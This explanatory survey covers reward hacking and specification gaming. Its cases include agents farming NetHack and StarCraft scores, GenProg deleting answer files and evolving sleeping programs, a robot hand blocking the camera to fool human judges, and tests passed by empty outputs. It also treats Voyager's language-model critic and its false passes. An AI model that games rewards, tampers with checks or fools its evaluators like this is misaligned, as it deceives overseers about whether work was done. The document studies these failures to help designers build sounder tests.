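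Time near the surface can also be preparation. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning program, AutoAscend, stayed on the first dungeon level until its hero reached experience level 8, then descended rapidly. Staying there raises the score but also strengthens the hero for the descent. The term "score farming" better fits entries designed to stay near the surface. Hambro and colleagues nevertheless concluded that many teams had pursued score at the expense of progress through the dungeon. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, just above a beginner's.

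Agents rewarded for their score sometimes descend well below the surface. Küttler and colleagues trained agents on the score in 2020. Those that played a monk and received an extra reward for unfamiliar observations reached level 5.4 on average, and one reached level 11. The researchers still doubted that the score would be a sufficient reward for learning to win.

Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests record achievements, as some human NetHack tournaments do. If each achievement counts only once, an agent gains nothing by repeating it, although it may then play for long stretches without reward. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) keeps the change in score as its agents' reward and also reports a separate measure of progress towards winning. This measure can reveal score farming, but agents still have an incentive to do it.

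### StarCraft agents that spared their enemies

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, two armies fight in the strategy game StarCraft II, and a separate learning agent controls each unit. The agents are meant to coordinate their attacks and defeat the enemy quickly. To guide them, the designers rewarded damage to enemy units, measured as lost hit points or shield points.

Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that regenerate over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. Instead of eliminating a Protoss unit when they could, they repeatedly let its shield recover and damaged it again.

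Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and a shield of 50, and the agent earns 1 point for each point of damage. Killing the enemy at once earns 150 points. Removing the shield and waiting for it to recharge earns 50 points per cycle, so three cycles earn as much as the kill, and the agent can still kill the enemy later. As in the boat race, the best plan is to collect the repeatable reward first and finish, if at all, near the end of the episode.

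Agents earned reward for every shield point the enemy lost but were not penalized when the shield recovered. If they had lost a point for each point the enemy regained, the cycle of damage and recovery would have earned zero. The designers patched the exploit, but Dharna and colleagues report that the agents then broke the simulator itself.

### Shaping rewards that cancel around a loop

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used the same kind of one-sided reward in a 1998 experiment. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes the experiment in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping.

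Klassen reduces the problem to a few positions in a row. The bicycle loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also earns 3 extra points for each step towards the goal, one step forward and one back earn it 2 − 1 = 1 point in total, and it can repeat this forever. If it also loses 3 extra points for each step back, it loses 2 points over the two steps, the same as without the extra rewards.

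Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that adding this F leaves the best policy unchanged. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse holds too.

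The reason is that nearly everything cancels when the extra rewards are added up. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). If the episode ends, the designer can get the same result by setting the final state's potential to zero. The extra total then depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy.

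In the constructed boat race, the designer could replace the target points with a potential of 10 for every tenth of the course behind the boat. If γ = 1 and the loop crosses the boundary between two of these sections, the boat gains 10 points going forward and loses 10 coming back on each lap, so 50 laps earn it nothing instead of 1,500. A boat that goes straight to the finish collects 90 points along the way, loses them when the potential drops to zero at the end, and keeps its prize of 100.

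With discounting, a single lap no longer adds up to zero. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the potential is minus the remaining distance, which is −40 where the lap begins. A 20-step lap then earns (0.99²⁰ − 1) × (−40) ≈ 7.3 points. Each later lap counts for less, and endless circling adds up to 40. A boat that sails to the finish from the same place also gains 40 from shaping, so circling has no advantage over finishing.

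Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, Φ(s). It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including mediocre ones. This is useful because training rarely finds the best policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any added reward of another form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, this result depends on an assumption about the environment's dynamics, which later work relaxed. A bonus of another form can still be harmless in a particular game. For example, the target points might have done no harm on a track without a lagoon.

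### What the shaping theorem leaves open

The theorem is about which policy is best, and an agent may still take very long to find it. Shaping helps most when the potential is close to the reward that the agent can still earn from each state. In one experiment that Klassen describes, the agent crosses a grid and must pick up four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential is an estimate of the remaining steps with a minus sign:

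Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here n is the number of flags collected, and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t = 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. This rewards intermediate steps, as OpenAI did with Minecraft items, without changing which policy is best.

A poor potential can slow learning. If a boat's potential were its straight-line closeness to the finish, the boat would gain reward by entering a dead-end inlet beside the finish line and lose it by turning back. Avoiding the inlet would still be the best policy, but the agent might need many more episodes to learn this than it would without shaping.

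Potential-based shaping does not correct the success test either. A test that rewards the agent for a crafting table it never crafted will still do so after shaping is added. In the boat race with γ = 1, finishing immediately and finishing after 800 steps of circling both earn 100, because the original reward does not depend on time, and shaping preserves this tie. A designer who wants a fast boat has to make the original reward give a lower return for slower finishes.

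When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on the others' policies. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the StarCraft battles, the potential could be the negative of the enemy's total hit points and shield points, which would reward damage and penalize regeneration. However, a game can have several equilibria, and shaping may affect which one the agents learn.

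### When a proxy can never be hacked

Potential-based shaping adds to a reward the designer already trusts, but often the designer has only a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a policy's proxy reward can never lower its true reward.

Let J₁(π) be the expected total true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected total on the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

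J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and unhackable if no such pair exists. In the boat race, finishing earns more true reward but circling earns more points, so the points are a hackable proxy.

Two kinds of proxy are unhackable. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, so it never reverses a ranking, but an agent learns nothing from it. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping to it gives an equivalent proxy.

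The main result of Skalse and colleagues is that nothing else is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. If neither reward is trivial and the pair is unhackable, the two rewards must be equivalent. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the formal result includes equivalent rewards.)

Their example of a cleaning robot helps explain why. A person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, there are eight policies, and the proxy never reverses the person's ranking of any two. A proxy that gives points only for the attic does reverse a ranking, because it puts cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the person would prefer.

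Now let the robot clean a room with some probability. The first proxy, which was safe for the eight fixed policies, becomes hackable:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the kitchen, and the attic half of the time | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always cleans only the attic | 1 | 1 |

A reward function sets the relative values of outcomes. Suppose a person values a clean kitchen as much as a clean attic, but the proxy gives no reward for the kitchen. If the robot can use random policies, it can trade any amount of one for any amount of the other, and some of these trades raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Every trade will raise both rewards, lower both, or leave both unchanged only if the two rewards give all outcomes the same relative values, which makes them equivalent.

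A policy's value is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. The set of stochastic policies has no gaps, so unless two reward functions rank all changes in those frequencies alike, some small change raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both sets contain a continuous region of policies.

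A finite set of policies has only finitely many pairs to compare, so a designer can start from the true reward and gradually change the weights until two policies tie. The resulting proxy no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it doesn't reverse any ranking. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that finite sets allow unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The guarantee has limited practical use because a designer would need to know the true reward to construct such a proxy, and many training methods use stochastic policies.

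Pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness when the quality of a result varies. In an adapted example, three places are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.1 to a person, and the test counts the first two as passes. An agent in the 0.5 place can stay there and be certain to pass. It can also move to one of the other two at random, which is worth 0.55 to the person on average but passes half the time. The test rewards staying, even though moving is worth slightly more to the person.

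The definition treats a negligible loss of 0.05 the same as a boat never finishing its race. It also counts policies that training would never produce and policies with a low proxy reward but a high true reward. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They recommend limiting the policies available to the agent, limiting how far it optimises the proxy, or checking the trained policy before using it.

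### Replies to the strict definition

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the result for finite sets. Suppose a set contains only two policies and the true reward ranks A above B. A proxy that ranks them the same way is equivalent, one that reverses them is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial, so the fourth kind of proxy does not exist for this set, contrary to the original result. The correction excludes sets in which all policies' action frequencies lie on a single line. The paper also derives the theorem about continuous sets from a broader theory that covers agents trained in an inaccurate model of the world as well as agents with an inaccurate reward.

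*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects the strict definition as impractical. It argues that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under some familiar behaviour, which it calls the base policy. Its definition of reward hacking requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy.

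In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic on a simulated highway. The true aim is short journey times, and the proxy is average speed, which tracks journey times when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. As with the boat in the lagoon, the agents' behavior had moved outside the conditions in which the proxy tracked the aim.

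The definition leads to a lower bound on the true gain over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The number χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from those of the base policy. The bound applies only if the base policy visits, at least occasionally, everything the new policy visits. Suppose r = 0.8. If a policy gains 1 on the proxy with χ² = 1, its true gain is at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If it gains 3 with χ² = 100, the bound is 1.25 × (3 − 6) = −3.75, which does not rule out a large loss.

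Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. They tested this in five environments. One is a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better and units differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty |
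|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave a worse result than the base policy every time, and adding the penalty gave a better one. However, the table shows the best penalty strength for each environment, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. A designer with only a proxy would have to choose the strength another way.

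The effect of a penalty also depends on what it measures. OpenAI penalized its Minecraft agent when its choice of actions departed from its starting model's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a small change in actions can lead to very different states over a long episode. In the pandemic and insulin environments, they found that training with a penalty on actions alone did not improve on the base policy, while training with a penalty on the states visited did.

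For CoastRunners, one could train a base policy on recordings of human races. The agent would then receive a large penalty for circling in the lagoon, because people rarely do it. The method helps less when no available policy can do the task even occasionally, as with the early agents that tried to find NetHack's Oracle.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the weaker definition from Laidlaw and colleagues and changes the proxy itself in response to feedback. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. This rules out reward hacking under that definition, but the repaired reward may still rank other policies in the wrong order.

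## What the catalogues of specification gaming record

The circling boat, the phantom crafting table and the hallucinated Oracle appear in published catalogues of AI systems that met an objective in a way their designers did not want. Many other entries come from outside open-ended games, but their tests have the same form and fail in similar ways. One of the simplest entries involves a robot arm and two Lego blocks.

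### A red block turned upside down

The task was to stack a red block on a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top, and collected the reward without stacking anything. Written as a pass-or-fail test, with h for the height of one block, the rule is:

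```python
def height_test(state):
    return (not state.arm_touches_red
            and state.red.bottom_face.z >= h)
```

If both blocks have height h and we ignore the studs, the red block's bottom face is at height h both when the block is stacked on the blue one and when it lies upside down on the table. Both results therefore earn the same reward, but flipping the block is much easier than stacking it.

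Krakovna and colleagues name two conditions that a fuller test needs. The red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the blue block's top face. In code, with a tolerance of two millimetres between the centres of the two faces:

```python
def stacked_test(state):
    red, blue = state.red, state.blue
    return (not state.arm_touches_red
            and red.top_face.z > red.bottom_face.z
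            and distance(red.bottom_face, blue.top_face) < 0.002)
```

| Where the red block ends up | Height test | Repaired test | Red stacked on blue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the blue block | true | true | yes |
| Upside down on the table | true | false | no |
| Upright on some other block | true | false | no |
| At the bottom of an upside-down stack, with blue on top | true | false | no |
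| Upright on the blue block, one stud off centre | true | false | yes |

The fourth row shows why lining up the faces is not enough. If the whole stack is upside down, the same two faces still meet, and only the upright condition rejects it. In the last row, the repaired test misses a success, because Lego blocks also hold together when they overlap by only some of their studs. The designer could accept this case by checking the height and the overlap separately, but that adds another condition to get right.

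A similar height measure failed, then failed again after its repair. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs or simulated creatures, varies them at random and keeps those with the highest score. Peter Krcah tried to breed jumping creatures this way. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved.

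Krcah then scored creatures by how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot into the air. As with the bottom face of the red block, the part Krcah measured got high without the intended behaviour. Scoring whichever part is lowest at each moment would have given the tower a score of zero and the falling pole a very low one.

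### Three catalogues with some of the same curators

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and selected 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand, and everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author of the paper. Only 11 of the collection's 27 headings concern specification gaming, covering badly chosen scores and exploited bugs. The rest cover unexpected but valid solutions and parallels with biology.

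Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. It began with 30 examples merged from earlier lists, including the one by Lehman and colleagues, and had grown to around 60 two years later. Anyone can submit an example through a form. Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition of specification gaming and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising. She spent only about ten hours on the list in its early years because other people find and summarise the examples. Each entry is therefore about as reliable as its source.

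Dharna and colleagues published the most recent catalogue in August 2026. They posted a call for anecdotes on social media and in their own networks, and wrote to researchers they thought had a story. Their 26 anecdotes represent the work of more than 100 people. They count 16 as newly documented and took the other 10 from interviews, blog posts and papers. The 16 include the hallucinated Oracle, which the Motif paper had already described in 2023, so "newly documented" can mean a new account of a known case. The collection mostly leaves out experiments staged to see whether a model would deceive or threaten someone.

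The three catalogues are not independent. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both the first and the third, and Krakovna is an author of the third. A story that appears in all of them may still rest on one researcher's account.

Retelling can also introduce errors. Dharna and colleagues write that agents in the StarCraft battles found a way around the simulator after the designers had stopped them from farming enemy shields. But Jakob Foerster, whose account they print, says the agents got around the simulator in the first experiments, which had no shaped reward. The order of the two exploits is therefore unclear.

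### Tests that an agent can pass by doing nothing

Krakovna's list includes a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. The programmer Tom Murphy wrote it in 2013 to learn Nintendo games from recordings of human play. It identified numbers in the console's memory that rose as the human played, then searched for button presses that would make them rise further. It played Tetris badly, and it paused the game permanently just before the next piece would have ended it.

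The same trick would pass a test for "do not lose", because the condition "the game is not over" stays true while the game is paused. Murphy's objective was not literally that. The designer can remove the pause button if the agent has no other use for it, or measure survival in game time, which stops during a pause. MineDojo's survival test uses game time.

A check on sorted lists had a similar fault. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by digital evolution, takes a set of tests from the user and breeds the versions that pass the most of them. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. In code, the check amounts to this:

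```python
def in_order(output):
    return all(output[i] <= output[i + 1]
               for i in range(len(output) - 1))
```

The function returns true unless it finds a pair of neighbours in the wrong order. An empty list has no such pair, so it always passes. The table shows two possible repairs, for a program that receives the numbers 3, 1 and 2.

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same numbers | Correct? |
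|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | true | true | true | yes |
| Empty list | true | false | false | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | true | true | false | no |
| 3, 1, 2 | false | false | false | no |

Checking the length rejects the empty list but accepts three copies of the same number. Checking that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input rejects both and still accepts every correct sort.

GenProg also got around two other rules. One experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, stored in files. One program deleted those files, and with nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave it and all the other programs a perfect score. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the score or forbidding certain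 behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs in all these cases.

### One camera angle, two milliseconds

A human judge can fail in the same way as a coded test if the evidence is incomplete. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, which Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward from their choices. When the task was to grasp an object with a robot hand, the agent instead learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

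This worked because a single camera image does not directly measure depth. If the camera is at the origin and looks along the z axis, a point at (x, y, z) appears in the image at (x/z, y/z). Suppose the object is at (20, 10, 100) and the hand at (10, 5, 50), in centimetres. Both appear at (0.2, 0.1), although they are 51 cm apart.

The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. A second camera would also have exposed the trick, or a coded test that read the positions of the hand and the object from the simulator. But the experiment was meant to find out whether human judgement could supply the reward, so a coded test would have defeated its purpose.

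Bird and Layzell's evolved radio, which Dharna and colleagues also include, passed a test that measured its output for too short a time. In 2002, they used digital evolution to configure a real circuit as an oscillator, which should produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs for its timing. The score rewarded producing any measurable output, matching the target frequency and keeping a steady rhythm, but it checked steadiness over only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

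One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from computers in the laboratory, and these were steady long enough to score well. This circuit would have failed if its output had been sampled for longer, but a circuit amplifying a steadier outside signal could still have passed. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to shield the circuit or test it in another room.

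Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with mutations, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first but then began to rise, and Ofria had to repair the test twice.

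Lehman and colleagues report that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria replaced these with random inputs like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then copy faster. Ofria finally succeeded by replacing the single check per mutation with continuous measurement in the main environment. He tracked copying speed along each line of descent and deleted any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

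### Routes that the simulator should not have allowed

Sometimes the test correctly detects the goal, but the agent reaches it by a route the designers thought impossible. Dharna and colleagues describe OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, published in 2020, in which two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable blocks, walls and ramps. Seekers were rewarded for finding the hiders, and hiders for staying hidden.

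The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked room entrances with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls.

Later, the seekers learned to move a box next to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climb the ramp, jump onto the box and surf it to the hiders' shelter. They could ride the box because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not on the ground. The hiders also found a bug. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

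A seeker that surfs into the shelter does find the hiders. Its success is a false pass only if the intended task includes moving in a physically plausible way, which the researchers did want. Writing a test for plausible movement would be difficult. Letting agents push themselves only while standing on the ground would be simpler, but it would also change how they move in ordinary play.

In the StarCraft battles, Foerster and his colleagues saw the reward rise and assumed their agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents were leaving the area where the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, which plays fairly well, then took over the units and fought for them.

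A test that checks only whether the team won correctly records a win. But this was a false pass, because the researchers wanted their agents to do the fighting. They changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. The agents then had to learn to control individual units and coordinate their attacks, which is much harder than running away.

A sound test can also give the wrong result when the simulator passes it a wrong number. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low forces on the plane and its pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, these solutions scored well because they applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, a force of 65,536 units is stored as 0. A designer can add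 a check that rejects any value outside the range the simulator can represent.

Dharna and colleagues divide cases into those with a flawed reward and those with a flawed environment, but call the distinction "necessarily fuzzy". Their sorting depends partly on how the designers repaired the fault. They put the StarCraft case under environments because the designers changed the boundary, and write that they would have put it under rewards if the designers had penalised the agents for leaving. Since the fault would have been the same either way, the division is more useful for showing where a repair can be made than for explaining what went wrong.

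### How often does this happen?

One reliable account can show that a failure is possible. The catalogues also show that similar failures occur under different training methods. Krcah's creatures came from digital evolution and the flipped block from reinforcement learning, but both exploited a measure of the height of one part. A designer can use these patterns as a checklist and ask whether a new test would accept an empty result, a paused game or an object seen from one side.

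The number of entries in a catalogue is almost no guide to how often specification gaming occurs, because it also depends on what share of cases is recorded. For example, a catalogue of 20 cases from 100,000 experiments could result from gaming in 0.1% of the experiments (100 cases), with one case in five recorded, or from gaming in 10% (10,000 cases), with one in 500 recorded.

Both calls for stories asked for surprises, so people had little reason to submit experiments in which the agent simply did the task. The 2026 call asked particularly for behaviour that someone might consider unsafe. Lehman and colleagues then kept about a third of what they received. This selection favours failures that are funny and easy to picture, so a test that rejects a stapler for being turned five degrees is unlikely to become a well-known anecdote.

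The catalogues also leave out cases. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers who find specification gaming usually fix the problem, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Some cases also go unnoticed. Foerster's group might have reported a successful StarCraft agent if they had looked only at the reward.

The curators still make claims about frequency. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", and Dharna and colleagues call creativity and mischief "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. Both groups have long experience in their fields, which gives their judgment some weight, but a collection of selected stories cannot establish either claim. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to measure how often they are surprised.

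An audit gives better evidence than a catalogue of how common faulty tests are, because it also includes the tests that work. For example, Song and colleagues' study of robot simulators shows how common faulty tests were in those simulators, though not how often a trained agent would exploit them.

### Upside-down robots and the limits of the definition

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and Move 37 at the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The move surprised experts and helped AlphaGo win the game. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution.

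These two examples are easy to separate because the rules of Go define winning completely. Any legal way of meeting the condition is correct, as it is for an XLand goal that is only a formula. Separating such examples is harder when the designer's intention is less exact than the test.

The catalogues differ on a six-legged robot that walked upside down. Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a large collection of gaits so that the robot could switch gaits when it was damaged. They recorded each gait as the percentage of time that each foot touches the ground, and used digital evolution in a simulator to find the fastest gait for every combination of percentages. They thought it was impossible to walk with all six feet at 0%, but the program found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

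Lehman and colleagues list this under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions". Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit and cite it as evidence that different training methods lead to reward hacking. Lehman and Clune co-authored both papers.

The first verdict fits the experiment's purpose better, because the researchers had explicitly asked for the fastest gait with no foot contact, and a robot whose feet no longer work could use such a gait. If they had wanted only upright walking, the same gait would have been a false pass. The test also ignored the first few tenths of a second, so it would pass the gait even if a foot touched the ground before the robot had turned over, whereas a test of the whole run would reject it.

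A fusion experiment is harder to classify. DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalls that the agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine.

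The plasma was stable, so the agent had achieved the stated goal. The physicists accepted that the agent had found a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would break the reactor. No one had specified that the agent must avoid damaging the reactor, since no engineer would have used those coils in that way. The team removed the coils from the agent's available actions and trained it again, and it learned to control the plasma without the strain on the reactor.

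## Success tests written or replaced by language models

People who knew the task in advance wrote nearly all the tests described so far. An agent that invents its own tasks needs a new test for each one. Some researchers let a language model judge every attempt, while others have a language model write the test as code.

### Voyager's critic

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, play Minecraft by writing programs. With one prompt, GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings and abilities. With another, it writes a JavaScript program for the task, and the game runs it. With a third, it acts as a critic and decides whether the task is done. The researchers used this critic to avoid coding a success test for every new task.

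After the program has run, the critic receives a text description of the game that covers the inventory, equipment, health, hunger, position, nearby blocks and the contents of chests. It also receives the task and some general advice on how to do it, but it isn't given the screen, the program or the state of the game before the program ran. It returns its reasoning, a verdict of true or false and, after a failure, a critique. In one example from the prompt, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the inventory holds a crafting table, planks and sticks. The correct verdict is false because the agent has the materials but hasn't crafted the pickaxe.

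The verdict determines what happens next:

- If it is true, Voyager stores the program in its skill library and asks for a new task.
- If it is false, the critique goes into the prompt for the next version of the program.
- After four unsuccessful versions, Voyager moves on to another task, though it may return to this one later.

When Voyager writes a new program, it looks up the five most relevant skills in the library and can build on them. So if a faulty program wrongly passes its check, Voyager stores it and may reuse it in later programs. The program's description wouldn't reveal the fault, because a model writes it from the code and not from what happened in the game.

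The repeated attempts also give the critic several chances to make this mistake. Suppose it wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts. If all four versions of a program fail, the chance that it accepts one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

### Rotten flesh as proof of a dead zombie

Several examples in the critic's prompt show what evidence to accept for a task. They work like state tests written in English, and they have the same weakness as the inventory test for eight logs. The false passes in the table are hypothetical.

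| Task | Evidence that the prompt accepts | How the agent could pass without doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 3 wood logs | Four logs in the inventory | It had the logs before the task began |
| Kill 1 zombie | Rotten flesh in the inventory | It got the flesh from an earlier kill or a chest |
| Eat 1 item of food | A full hunger bar | The bar was already full |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat nearby | It is standing beside a village field |

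Evidence from earlier tasks accumulates because the agent keeps its inventory between tasks, even when it dies. Giving the critic the earlier state as well would remove most of these false passes but make the prompt longer. For tasks that involve killing zombies, the game's kill count would be better evidence than anything in the inventory.

Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes missed a success because it failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. A better prompt could get the critic to recognise string, but it would still miss some kills because spiders don't always drop it.

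### How much the critic helped

Voyager obtained 63 different items within 160 prompting iterations. Removing the critic reduced the number of items by 73%, more than removing either of the other two kinds of feedback, error messages and reports from the game.

This drop shows that the critic was useful, but not how often its verdicts were right. Without the critic, Voyager wrote four versions of a program for every task, so it could try only 40 tasks if each version took one iteration. The full system could move on as soon as a version passed. Removing the critic also removed its critiques, so the drop combines both effects. The critic's false passes can't directly inflate the item count, though, since that depends on what the agent obtained.

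Two other systems in the same experiments show that a good success check isn't enough for an agent to do well. Reflexion had Voyager's critic and collected five items in each of its three runs. AutoGPT counted a step as done if the program ran without an error, so a program that searched for iron and found none could pass. AutoGPT still collected between 11 and 25 items. The researchers gave both systems the goal of exploring and collecting as many items as possible. AutoGPT broke this goal into smaller ones and Reflexion did not. This difference probably mattered more than the quality of the success check.

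Voyager's critic also couldn't judge the shape of a building, because the version of GPT-4 it used accepted only text. When Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, people looked at the structures and wrote the critiques instead.

### Naming the goal after the episode

Voyager chooses a task and then attempts it. LMA3, the agent in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), can also act first and have its goals identified afterwards. It plays a text game set in a kitchen, where it can open cupboards, cut vegetables and cook. After each 25-step episode, ChatGPT reads the transcript and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. The agent then learns from each listed goal as a success.

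After one initial random episode, LMA3 spends 4,000 episodes practising goals from this list that ChatGPT has confirmed using a separate prompt. Later, ChatGPT also generates harder goals by combining two to four that the agent has already reached.

Because the judge reads the whole transcript, it can handle goals such as using the oven for the second time, which a state test would need a counter to detect. But if ChatGPT lists a goal that the agent never achieved, the agent learns the wrong actions for it. The confirmation prompt may catch this error, but not if ChatGPT has the same misunderstanding when answering both prompts.

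Some of the goals also have no exact definition to check against. Colas and colleagues tried giving ChatGPT more abstract examples, such as hiding an object. If the agent puts a potato in the fridge and closes the door, it may have hidden the potato or just stored it. The outcomes that count as success for such a goal depend on how people use the word, so they used a language model instead of writing rules.

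### Judging from video

Models that score video, such as MineDojo's MineCLIP, can evaluate tasks that have no coded test, like MineDojo's haunted house task. However, someone still has to choose the minimum MineCLIP score that counts as success.

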